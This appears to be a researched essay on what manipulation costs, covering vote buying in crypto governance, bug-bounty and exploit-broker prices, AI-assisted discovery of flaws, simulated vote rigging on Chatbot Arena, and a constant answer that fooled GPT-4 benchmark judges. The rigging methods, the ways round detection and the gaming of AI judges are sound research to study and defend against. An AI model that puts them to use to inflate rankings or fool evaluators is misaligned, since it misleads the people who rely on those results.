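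Votes sell for more when every vote has some effect. Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, regularly distributes new tokens among its trading pools in proportion to the votes each pool receives. Projects that want more tokens for their pool openly pay voters through sites such as Votium. If 10 million votes allocate $1 million of tokens, each vote directs ten cents' worth. A project can pay up to ten cents per vote without losing money, and competition between projects pushes the price towards that limit. In a majority vote, a few extra votes usually change nothing, so nobody will pay much for them until the result is close.

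An attacker can borrow a majority of votes instead of buying them individually. In April 2022 someone borrowed about $1 billion of cryptocurrency for the few seconds a single transaction takes. The loan gave the borrower more than two-thirds of the votes in a project called Beanstalk, enough to approve a proposal sending its reserves to the borrower. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million. At the main lender's usual fee of 0.09%, the loan would have cost around $900,000. Requiring people to hold their tokens for a day before voting would have prevented the attack.

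### The dispute over Ukraine's minerals

Token holders also settle some bets on Polymarket. Anyone can propose a result for a finished market by putting down a deposit. If others keep challenging it, the holders of UMA, a separate token, vote on the answer. Their vote can change the official result, whereas the trades that shifted the Bitcoin price changed the number used to settle a contract. Holders who vote with the majority earn rewards, and those who don't lose a small part of their tokens.

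In March 2025, UMA voters settled a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. They settled it as "yes", although no deal had been signed and "yes" shares had recently cost about nine cents. Traders had exchanged about $7 million on the market. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own guidance on the question, but refused refunds because it did not regard the vote as a failure of the market.

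A user of the social network X accused one large holder of casting about five million tokens from three accounts, a quarter of all the votes. UMA was trading at a little over a dollar, so those tokens were worth perhaps $6.5 million, about as much as all the trading in the market. These two figures are a poor guide to whether an attack would be profitable, because the holder still had the tokens after the vote, and trading volume counts a share again each time it changes hands. The final payout was probably well below $7 million.

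The net cost of voting dishonestly is the penalty for losing, if the vote goes the other way, plus any fall in the tokens' value:

**net cost = expected penalty + value of tokens held × fall in their price**

If the scandal took 5% off UMA's price, a holder with $6.5 million of tokens would lose $325,000. A "yes" share bought for nine cents gains 91 cents, so the holder would need about 357,000 of them to break even. Buying that many in a market of this size would be difficult without pushing the price above nine cents. If UMA's price fell only 1%, the holder would need about 71,000 shares, and the attack would be much easier to justify.

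The accusation also came without proof that the holder had bet on "yes". One trader argued that the same large holders vote in every dispute, don't bet on Polymarket, and had picked the answer they expected to win to avoid the penalty. This is plausible but not very reassuring, because the rules reward voters for predicting one another, which is the weakness Buterin's bribe exploits. If people expect a quarter of the votes to go one way, some will follow, and the large holder may decide the result without owning a majority or paying anyone.

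Outvoting everybody would be more expensive. If five million tokens were a quarter of the votes, about 20 million tokens were voted. An attacker opposed by all of them would need at least another 20 million, which would cost well over $20 million because such a large purchase would raise the price. That is far more than the minerals market was worth. But the attacker could use the same tokens to vote in every dispute and profit from all the disputed markets they can bet on, so a vote that is too expensive to attack for one $7 million market may be worth attacking for several much larger ones.

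## Software flaws: bug bounties and exploit brokers' offers

Unlike most vote buyers, who hide what they pay, people who buy software flaws often publish their prices because they want strangers to bring them flaws that nobody else knows about. The published prices are only offers, and the deals themselves usually stay secret.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that could let an outsider do something its makers didn't intend, such as reading the messages on a phone. An exploit is a working attack that uses the mistake. On a modern phone, an attacker typically needs a chain of vulnerabilities: one to get into an app, another to get out of the sandbox (the barrier between the app and the rest of the phone), and another to take over the kernel, the core of the operating system.

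Apple's rewards show that most of the value of an exploit chain lies in completing it. Someone who uses a malicious web page to run their own code inside the Safari browser can earn up to $10,000. The maximum rises to $300,000 if they also escape the sandbox, and to $1 million if they reach the kernel.

### Two kinds of buyer

Software makers pay bounties so that they can fix flaws. AI companies now run similar programmes for people who defeat their models' safeguards. Brokers buy exploits to resell to customers who will use them, often governments. One broker, Crowdfense, is based in the United Arab Emirates and sells to a group of institutional clients, according to Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*.

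Both kinds of buyer publish maximum prices. The brokers' prices in this table come from Crowdfense's 2024 list, as reported in SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. Google's figures are its 2026 maximums, with those for Android reported by SecurityWeek and those for Chrome in TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million*.

| Target | Maker's maximum bounty | Crowdfense's offer |
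|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $2 million | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone | $1.5 million | Up to $5 million |
| Safari browser | $1 million | Up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome browser | $250,000 | Up to $3 million |

The two offers in each row are for similar but not identical attacks. Apple's $2 million is for taking over an iPhone's kernel remotely without the owner touching anything. It rises to $5 million if the attack also defeats Lockdown Mode, a setting for people at unusual risk, and works on a test version of the software. Google's $1.5 million is for a similar attack on the security chip in its Pixel phones. Its Chrome reward can roughly double if the attack beats a particular defence. Crowdfense's top price was higher, at $9 million, for an iPhone or Android exploit that arrives by text message and needs no action from the owner, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering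 $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

### Why brokers offer more

A broker's customers pay for exploits that are secret, because once Apple learns of a flaw and fixes it, the exploit stops working on every phone that installs the update. The seller therefore has to keep quiet and sell to nobody else. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* says that brokers may pay more, but that their money comes with conditions, "including buying your silence". Researchers who report to Google can publish their work under their own names. Google doesn't reward a flaw that the finder has already passed to a broker, so researchers can't be paid by both.

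Brokers also need a more finished product, because a spy agency wants an exploit that works on the first attempt and doesn't crash the target's phone. Google will accept a report that demonstrates the flaw and let the researcher send a working exploit later.

The seller's risks also explain some of the difference. Selling an exploit abroad may break export or sanctions laws, and a seller who isn't paid can hardly complain in public. Suppose Apple would pay $2 million for an exploit and a broker offers $5 million. If the researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that the broker will pay, the offer is worth $3 million on average. If the researcher would also want $1.2 million to make up for the legal risk and lost publicity, the broker's offer is worth $1.8 million, which is less than Apple's.

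The final user pays a different price from either of these, because the broker adds a margin and may spread the cost over several customers. Few of these sales become public. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation that separates reported payments from offers, lists $900,000 that the security firm Azimuth received for unlocking the iPhone of one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. Apple now offers up to $500,000 for getting sensitive data out of a locked device. But the $900,000 was paid a decade ago, by a customer in a hurry, for access to one phone.

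### Maximum offers and typical payments

Very few researchers earn the maximum bounty. Apple announced in 2025 that it had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each. It paid $500,000 for several of the reports, so the median researcher probably received much less than the average. Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, an average of about $23,000 each.

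The figures per flaw are lower still. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies Google's main bounty programme using the company's internal records. In the second half of 2024, the programme's highest advertised reward for a single flaw was $101,010, and the average reward was $4,175. That average leaves out wasted work, because most reports don't lead to a confirmed flaw and most newcomers never find one. On Chrome, only the first person to report a flaw gets paid.

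Some large rewards have never been claimed. In 2025 Apple offered $100,000 for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the Mac's check on downloaded programs, and said nobody had ever shown it one. The people best able to find one may prefer to look for iPhone flaws that earn $2 million.

### Whether higher rewards bring in more flaws

Bounties can be good value for the software maker. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner compared the Chrome and Firefox browsers' bounty programmes. Over three years, Chrome paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws and Firefox about $570,000 for 190. Each programme cost roughly as much as employing one security engineer and found far more flaws than one engineer was likely to. These sums exclude the pay of staff who check the reports, and the comparison doesn't measure how many of the flaws the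 companies' own engineers would have found anyway.

One reason to pay outsiders is that each person soon runs out of ways to find flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Thomas Maillart and colleagues, 2017) studied 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs them for other companies. Researchers' chances of finding another flaw in the same software fell faster than the rewards rose, so they had good reason to move to a newly launched programme. A company that wants to find more flaws therefore needs new researchers, not just more work from the same ones.

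Economists measure the response to pay as an elasticity:

**elasticity = percentage change in flaws reported ÷ percentage change in average reward**

In *Hacking for Good* (2021), Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng used HackerOne's data to estimate the elasticity of valid reports with respect to the reward. Their estimate was between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling the reward would bring in only 10–20% more valid reports. However, companies choose their own rewards, and a company with well-protected software may pay more because its flaws are hard to find. That would make rewards look less effective than they are, and it is difficult to adjust for completely.

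The Google study has a cleaner test. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left the rewards for the least sensitive ones unchanged. The programme's rewards had barely changed since 2013. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it:

| Kind of flaw | Per month, before | Per month, after | Average reward, before | Average reward, after | Elasticity |
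|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 |

If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, Google spent about $148,000 more a month to get 13 more flaws, or roughly $11,500 each. That is nearly three times the average reward, because Google also paid more for flaws that people would have reported anyway. By the same calculation, each extra flaw of high or critical severity cost about $17,000.

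For flaws in the most sensitive systems, the estimated elasticity was 7.24, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 32. The study's figures imply that Google received about one report of such a flaw every three months before rewards rose and a little over three a month afterward, so the estimate depends on only about six flaws from before the increase. Researchers probably responded more strongly where rewards rose most, but the exact elasticity is very uncertain.

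The evidence on the total number of flaws is weaker. Flaws rose by only 11% in two other Google programmes that hadn't changed their advertised rewards, which supports the idea that higher rewards had an effect. But the average reward in those programmes still rose by 76%, so averages can change a lot for reasons other than advertised rewards. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, which may have attracted attention of its own. When Wang and colleagues left out cloud flaws, the total no longer rose, though the number in sensitive systems still did.

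The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive, and experienced researchers turned to more valuable flaws. Google's higher rewards may have drawn some of the productive newcomers from other companies' programmes. In that case, the effect could be much smaller if every company raised its rewards together.

### What a rising offer means

The top prices for phone exploits have risen steeply. Zerodium, an American broker, offered up to $500,000 for an iPhone exploit on its first public price list in 2015, SecurityWeek reported. By 2019 it was offering $2 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks*. Crowdfense raised its top offer from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, and Apple doubled its own from $1 million to $2 million in November 2025.

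The obvious explanation is that phones have become harder to attack. Apple gives this as its reason, saying that new protections make exploits slower and harder to develop. It also says the only system-level attacks it sees on iPhones come from spyware that costs millions of dollars to build. Apple has an interest in saying its phones are hard to attack, but the brokers' prices are at least consistent with that claim.

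Brokers would also pay more if more governments wanted to spy on phones, even if exploits were no harder to develop. The number of exploits sold would help to tell these explanations apart, because it should fall if targets are getting harder and rise if demand is growing, but brokers don't publish their sales.

A high offer can also come from an unusually eager buyer. In 2023 Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million for iPhone and Android exploits when Crowdfense's public maximum was $3 million. The phones were the same, so their security can't explain the difference. Operation Zero may have had richer customers, or needed to pay extra because many researchers won't sell to Russia. It may also have wanted the publicity, and it would have to pay only if someone supplied an exploit. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, thought rival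 brokers were probably paying more than the prices on their public lists, which they hadn't updated. If so, some of the increase in Crowdfense's listed prices a year later reflected what it was already paying.

All this makes it risky to judge a phone's security by a broker's price list, although Stuart Schechter has proposed measuring security by the price of a flaw. A listed price may triple because the phone is better protected, because the broker has a new customer, or because the broker's web page was overdue for an update.

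### What AI charges to find a flaw

For most of this history, the main cost of a flaw was the time of a few highly skilled people. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could do much of this work by itself. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report what some of its searches cost. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the cost of the Linux exploit:

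| Target | Cost of using the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs | A 27-year-old flaw that lets outsiders crash a machine, and several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg, widely used video software | About $10,000 for several hundred runs | Several important flaws |
| Linux kernel | Under $2,000 | A working exploit for a flaw that was already known |

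The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could tell beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed. The cost of finding the flaw therefore includes the cost of the other runs.

The $20,000 is a better figure, but it also paid for other findings. If there were at least 36 of them, each cost under $560 on average, compared with the $4,175 that Google was paying per flaw in late 2024. This comparison makes the model look somewhat cheaper than it was, because its findings varied in seriousness and the $20,000 doesn't include the cost of the staff who set up the search or the contractors who checked serious flaws before Anthropic reported them. Most of the flaws were also of a type that existing software can confirm automatically, which kept false alarms rare, and flaws that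 need a person to judge them would cost more.

An attacker must also turn a flaw into a working exploit. To test this skill, Anthropic gave the model 50 known crashes in Firefox and five attempts at each. The model produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, managed two. The test removed Firefox's sandbox and some other protections, so it covered roughly the step for which Apple pays up to $10,000 in Safari, not the complete chain worth $1 million. However, Carlini and colleagues describe a complete browser attack in which the model combined four flaws and escaped the sandbox. That attack is much closer to what brokers buy, and it suggests that the more expensive steps may get cheaper too.

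In its June 2026 review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability. Most of these tests measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. The review found it less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

The companies that used it reported large gains. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* says its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software in the first month, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 flaws using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with five to ten in a usual month. The figures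 don't show how much extra effort the companies put in. A firm that searches all its code at once for the first time will also find a backlog of old flaws, so the next month's search should find fewer.

Cheaper discovery of flaws helps whoever acts on it first. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by a co-author of the Epoch review, predicts that it will favour defenders in the long run, but that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because software makers and users are slow to install fixes. The model's price per flaw does not account for that delay, although an attacker only needs the flaw to remain unfixed until the attack.

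### Too many reports

AI also made it almost free to write a report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Checking one still takes an engineer's time, so the cost to the company is:

**cost per valid report = reward + (cost of checking one report ÷ share of reports that are valid)**

Suppose a bug bounty program spends $100 checking each report and pays an average reward of $1,000 for valid ones. Each valid report costs the program $1,500 if one report in five is valid, but $6,000 if only one in fifty is, and most of that $6,000 is spent checking invalid reports. If a report costs the sender $1 to generate and has a 1% chance of earning $1,000, it brings in $10 on average, so it makes sense to send thousands.

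Several programmes closed or changed their prices in 2026:

- **curl.** The developers of this widely used tool for transferring data ended their bounty in January. They moved security reports to GitHub at the same time, but went back to HackerOne in February after deciding that the move had been a mistake, as *curl security moves again* (2026) explains. They had stopped paying for reports but still needed a good way to receive them.
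- **GitHub.** From 27 July, the company cut its public reward for a critical flaw from at least $20,000 to a fixed $10,000. Researchers in its invitation-only programme can earn $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).
- **Google's open-source software.** On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in these products, for which it had paid between $100 and $31,337. It expects to give an update in early 2027, Poireault (2026) writes in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Reports about attacks on the supply chain, the process that builds and distributes the software, are still welcome.

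Google had first tried a smaller change in March, when it began to demand stronger proof for some reports and stopped rewarding certain minor flaws, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Some reports had described imaginary ways to trigger a flaw, while others had found real mistakes in code that no attacker could reach. By October, the "vast majority" of automated reports were still invalid.

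Demanding proof makes a false report take more work to produce, and lowering the public reward makes it less profitable. GitHub can still pay well for good work through its invitation-only tier, without offering the same rewards to everyone with a chatbot. But a talented newcomer now earns a third as much for the same flaw, and the Google study suggests that a few productive newcomers can matter a great deal.

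A lower bounty in 2026 may therefore mean that flaws have become easier to find, or only that the company has too many reports to read. Google raised its top Android rewards by half and cut many Chrome rewards, but it still expects to pay out more in total than in 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. This would make sense if AI had made ordinary flaws cheap and plentiful while the hardest exploits remained scarce. The brokers' lists can't confirm this, because the Crowdfense prices published in early 2026 dated from 2024, before any of these models existed.

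## AI leaderboards: attacks simulated on past votes

The best available figures for what a place on an AI leaderboard costs come from simulations, in which researchers added false votes to a stored copy of the real ones. Most of this work concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare AI models. It began in 2023 as a PhD project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. The company reports more than 5 million monthly users.

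### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Votes cast after the names appear don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena calls each contest a battle.

Ranking models by the share of battles they win would be unfair, because some face weaker opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method for ranking the players in any set of one-to-one contests. It gives each model a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

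**chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))**

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A 10-point lead gives a model a 51.4% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead gives it a 64% chance. A program finds the ratings that best fit all the votes so far, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, and sorts the models by rating.

A surprising result moves the ratings more than an expected one. If a model had a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its rating almost twice as much as a loss to an equally rated model would. The program also fits all the ratings together, so a vote can affect models that weren't in the battle. When model A beats model B, A's rating rises, and so does the rating of a model that has often beaten A.

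### Recognising a model by its answers

Someone who wants to vote for a particular model must first work out which answers it wrote. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed how in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, published in January 2025. Asking "Who are you?" often works, but Arena throws out votes where an answer contains a model's name, so the researchers trained a program to recognise models by their choice of words.

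For each prompt, the researchers collected 50 answers from the target model and 50 from a mix of other models, and counted how often each word appeared. They trained a simple classifier on 80% of the answers to identify the target model's, and tested it on the rest. With ordinary English prompts, it was right 92% to 96% of the time for the main models. With the best kinds of prompt, such as maths problems or questions in Spanish, it was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Answer length alone also identified the target model more often than chance.

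### From fifth place to first

The researchers then replayed an attack on 1,670,250 stored votes. Their simulated attacker submitted prompts, voted for the target model whenever it recognised one of the target's answers, and otherwise didn't vote. They called each prompt an interaction, whether or not a vote followed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in fifth place with 47,703 votes, and lifting it took:

| New position | False votes | Interactions |
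|---|---|---|
| 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 3rd | 2,367 | 144,000 |
| 2nd | 2,809 | 184,000 |
| 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker needed about 66 interactions per vote because the simulated site chose models roughly at random from about 129. Most of the effort went into moving from fourth place to third, which took about 2,000 votes. The final step to first place took only 318. An average number of votes per place would be misleading, since the number needed for each step depends on the gap between two neighbouring ratings.

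Models with few votes are easier to move. Llama-13B, in last place with 2,443 votes, climbed 50 places with 1,304 false votes. Pushing a rival down can also take fewer votes than pushing a favourite up. Lifting the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, while dropping the leader to second by voting against it took 557.

These vote counts leave out some of the attacker's mistakes. The simulation assumed the classifier was wrong 5% of the time. At that rate, the attacker would mistake another model for Claude in about 10,000 of the 203,000 battles Claude wasn't in, so the 3,127 votes can't include these errors. The mistaken votes would be spread over many other models and might not hurt the attack much, but they would give the site about four times as many suspicious votes to notice.

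### What first place would cost

If the site has no defences, the attacker's main expense is collecting answers to train the classifier. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. For each prompt, fifty answers of 512 tokens cost 12.8 cents from a commercial model at $5 per million tokens, and 4.6 cents from an open model at $1.80. Using ten commercial models and twenty open ones therefore costs about $2.20 per prompt. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues prepared 200 prompts, so they estimate a total of $440. The cost would be lower if the site let the attacker repeat the same few prompts.

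The general cost sum can be used to estimate what defences might add. Arena doesn't publish the limits needed for the sum, so this is only an illustration. Suppose the site blocks an account after 100 interactions and each account costs ten cents, about the average price of a text-message verification in the UK. The attacker then needs 2,060 accounts, which cost $206 and bring the total to $646.

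Now suppose the site ignores votes on any prompt it has seen before. The attacker has to submit a prompt before finding out which models will answer it, so every interaction needs a new prompt with its own classifier. At $2.20 each, 206,000 prompts cost about $453,000. The total changes with the assumptions as follows:

| Assumptions | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 100 interactions per account, 10 cents per account | $646 |
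| The same, plus a CAPTCHA for each interaction at $2 per thousand | $1,058 |
| 10 interactions per account, 10 cents per account | $2,500 |
| 10 interactions per account, $1 per account | $21,040 |
| 100 interactions per account, 10 cents per account, a new prompt each time | About $453,000 |
| The same, but the target appears in 10% of battles | About $69,000 |

The last row matters because the site may show a new model much more often than an old one, and developers most want a high rank at launch. None of the totals includes an expected penalty, such as the damage to a developer's reputation if someone discovered the manipulation.

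The prompt rule makes an attack far more expensive than any other defence in the table does, but only for an outsider. A developer promoting its own model could log every answer the model gives and look for a match, or train the model to leave a hidden mark in its text. It wouldn't need a classifier, and the total cost would fall back to a few hundred dollars. The $453,000 figure therefore probably overstates the protection against developers, who have the most to gain from a high rank.

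### Voting on other models' battles

The attacker in this simulation wasted more than 98% of its interactions. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker that made use of them. It tried to identify both models in every battle, then calculated whether a win, a loss, a tie or no vote would most improve the target's rating relative to the model one place above it. This version requires a copy of the past votes, but a second version that used only the published ratings did almost as well.

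For models that started in about 92nd place, the gains were:

| Battles | Places gained by voting only on the target's battles | Places gained by voting on every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

Even if the target never appeared, the method raised it by five or six places with 20,000 votes on battles between other models.

Min and colleagues say that an attacker can improve a model's rank with hundreds of votes, far fewer than the other team's 206,000 interactions. Much of the difference comes from how the two teams count and which models they chose. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their votes correspond to the other team's interactions. Their detailed results start at 5,000 votes, or about 1,000 per place gained, for models in the lower part of the ranking.

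In the new simulation, 20,000 votes lifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth, while the same step took 18,000 interactions in the earlier one. Across 22 models, 20,000 votes gained about two places on average with the new method and about one with the old. Reaching the top of the ranking still takes many votes with the new method.

It weakens the prompt rule more. Min and colleagues trained a single classifier on answers from 25 models to 4,000 prompts, and it identified the right model 79% of the time on prompts it had never seen. Those 100,000 answers would cost $256 at the length and top price assumed above, and the attacker would also need a few hours on two graphics processors. With such a classifier, an attacker could use a new prompt every time for hundreds of dollars instead of hundreds of thousands. The lower accuracy reduces the effect. When the attacker couldn't identify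 the models in half of the battles, 20,000 votes gained four to six places instead of nine or ten.

Adding 100,000 honest votes alongside 20,000 false ones reduced the attacker's gain by at most about one place. This is some evidence that the gains persist, but the honest votes were spread over 129 models, so each model received only about 1,500.

### Catching false voters

Both teams tested spotting attackers by comparing each account's votes with how people usually vote. This catches an attacker who votes at random in battles that don't involve the target, but not one who votes for the higher-ranked model in those battles, as an ordinary visitor often would.

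Yangsibo Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly wrong ratings to expose attackers who copy them. Larger errors catch more attackers but make the public ranking less accurate.

The more efficient attack was also hard to detect. When the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the places gained. Min and colleagues then tried discarding every vote in which a model with more than a 70% chance of winning had lost, but the attacker still gained six or seven places. This filter would also discard honest upsets, the votes most needed to correct a wrong rating.

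Yangsibo Huang and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough money could hire people to vote, so they judge a defence by how much it adds to the cost of an attack.

### When two votes decide first place

Rankings can be fragile without any attack. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Testing every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings in full to check the result.

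| Ranking | Contests removed to change first place | Share of all contests |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena, for questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| MT-bench, with expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena data were older and smaller than the 1.7 million votes used in the simulations. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and the second-placed one had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those two losses from the data moved it to first place.

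An attacker can't delete other people's votes, but adding a few wins should close such a small gap just as well. At 66 interactions per vote, three extra wins would take about 200 interactions, or two accounts in the illustration above. So under the same defences, the cost of first place can range from almost nothing to hundreds of thousands of dollars, depending on the size of the gap at the time.

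The researchers suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses carefully written questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models, so wider gaps between them might be part of the reason.

When first place depends on two votes, it is weak evidence of which model is better, even if nobody cheated. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst positions that the margins of error allow, such as 1 to 4. A reader who treats overlapping spreads as a tie won't be misled by a few false votes. To mislead that reader, an attacker would have to move a model clear of its neighbours' spreads, and neither simulation measured how many false votes that would take.

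### Submitting many versions

A developer can also gain places without false votes. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined data on 2 million battles and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

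Testing many versions helps because each rating is partly luck. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating up or down by 5 points (one standard deviation). The highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average. If the developer releases that version without disclosing the others, its public rating starts with those extra 10 points.

Arena disputed several of the paper's claims. It said that a claimed gain of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of luck, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also argued that new votes soon remove the advantage. If a version gains 11 points by luck in its first 3,000 votes and then receives 9,000 more, the early votes make up a quarter of the total, and fewer than 3 points should remain. This argument is good for the long run but weaker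 for launch day, when the developer is seeking publicity.

Arena also said that it treats all developers alike and that its policy had been public since March 2024. The policy from LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site at the time, describes anonymous tests with private results, but as of May 2024 it didn't mention testing several versions of a model. The blogger Simon Willison objected that the operators' first public replies, which he quoted from social media, didn't address the main complaint, that developers could pick the best score and hide the rest.

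The versions may also really differ, and then testing helps a developer find the best one, as Arena says. But the version that wins the most votes isn't necessarily the most useful. In April 2025 Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was customised to appeal to voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena added the publicly available version separately and changed its rules.

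Singh and colleagues write that heavy testing also gives developers data they can train on. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this test has only 500 questions and an automated judge, so it doesn't show what would happen with real voters.

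This route can be very cheap for a developer that has already built the versions. At $5 per million tokens, 3,000 answers from each of 27 versions would cost about $207. The figure excludes the cost of building the versions, battles in which nobody votes, and any fee to Arena, which sells evaluations to developers. It is similar to the cost of the 2,060 fake accounts, but the votes are genuine and the rules allow this approach, so the developer runs little risk of a penalty.

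Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and cap the number of private versions, perhaps at three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sets out the rules as of 30 April 2026, adopts neither proposal. Developers may still test several versions and get the results privately. If the votes came in before a model's release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also keeps a public list of retired models, as the researchers had asked.

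### Defences on the live site

Nobody has published a test of these attacks against Arena's working defences. Both teams that simulated vote rigging warned the operators in 2024 and kept their false votes off the real leaderboard. The simulations used votes from January 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be easier or harder to recognise. Min and colleagues also tried their classifier on answers from the real site. For three models, it correctly identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers. They used a mode in which votes don't affect the ranking, so they didn't test whether Arena would have blocked the votes.

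When Yangsibo Huang and colleagues published their paper, the site already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users. They reported that the operators were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA. In 2025 LMArena announced logins as part of a rebuilt site and said it was working on security. Its older *Chatbot Arena Policy* describes the planned logins as optional. In its current FAQ, LMArena invites people to vote as often as they like and mentions no limit per account, so outsiders can't tell which row of the cost table is closest to reality.

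Other changes affect the cost indirectly. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that since May 2026 the rankings have included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles. This has meaningfully increased daily votes, so each false vote should count for less. In July 2026 Arena recalculated one model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The log gives no reason, but the change shows that Arena can discard all the votes from a period, including any an attacker had paid for.

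In January 2025 the operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that none had occurred, because the most successful attackers in the simulations cast votes that looked normal.

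## AI judges, training data and safeguards: costs found by testers

Collecting enough human votes to rank a new model can take weeks or months, so developers also use benchmarks in which an AI model acts as the judge and scores the answers. Rigging one of these benchmarks requires only an answer that the judge scores too highly, without any fake accounts.

### A constant answer that beat real models

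Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested three popular benchmarks with a program that ignored the question and gave the same meaningless answer every time. A person would have marked all its answers as worthless. The AI judge, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, scored it above the best verified models of the time:

| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model, before October 2024 |
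|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (wins against a reference model) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (wins against a reference model) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (marks out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The researchers succeeded with an answer they had designed for the judge and then improved by automated trial and error, without seeing the benchmark's questions.

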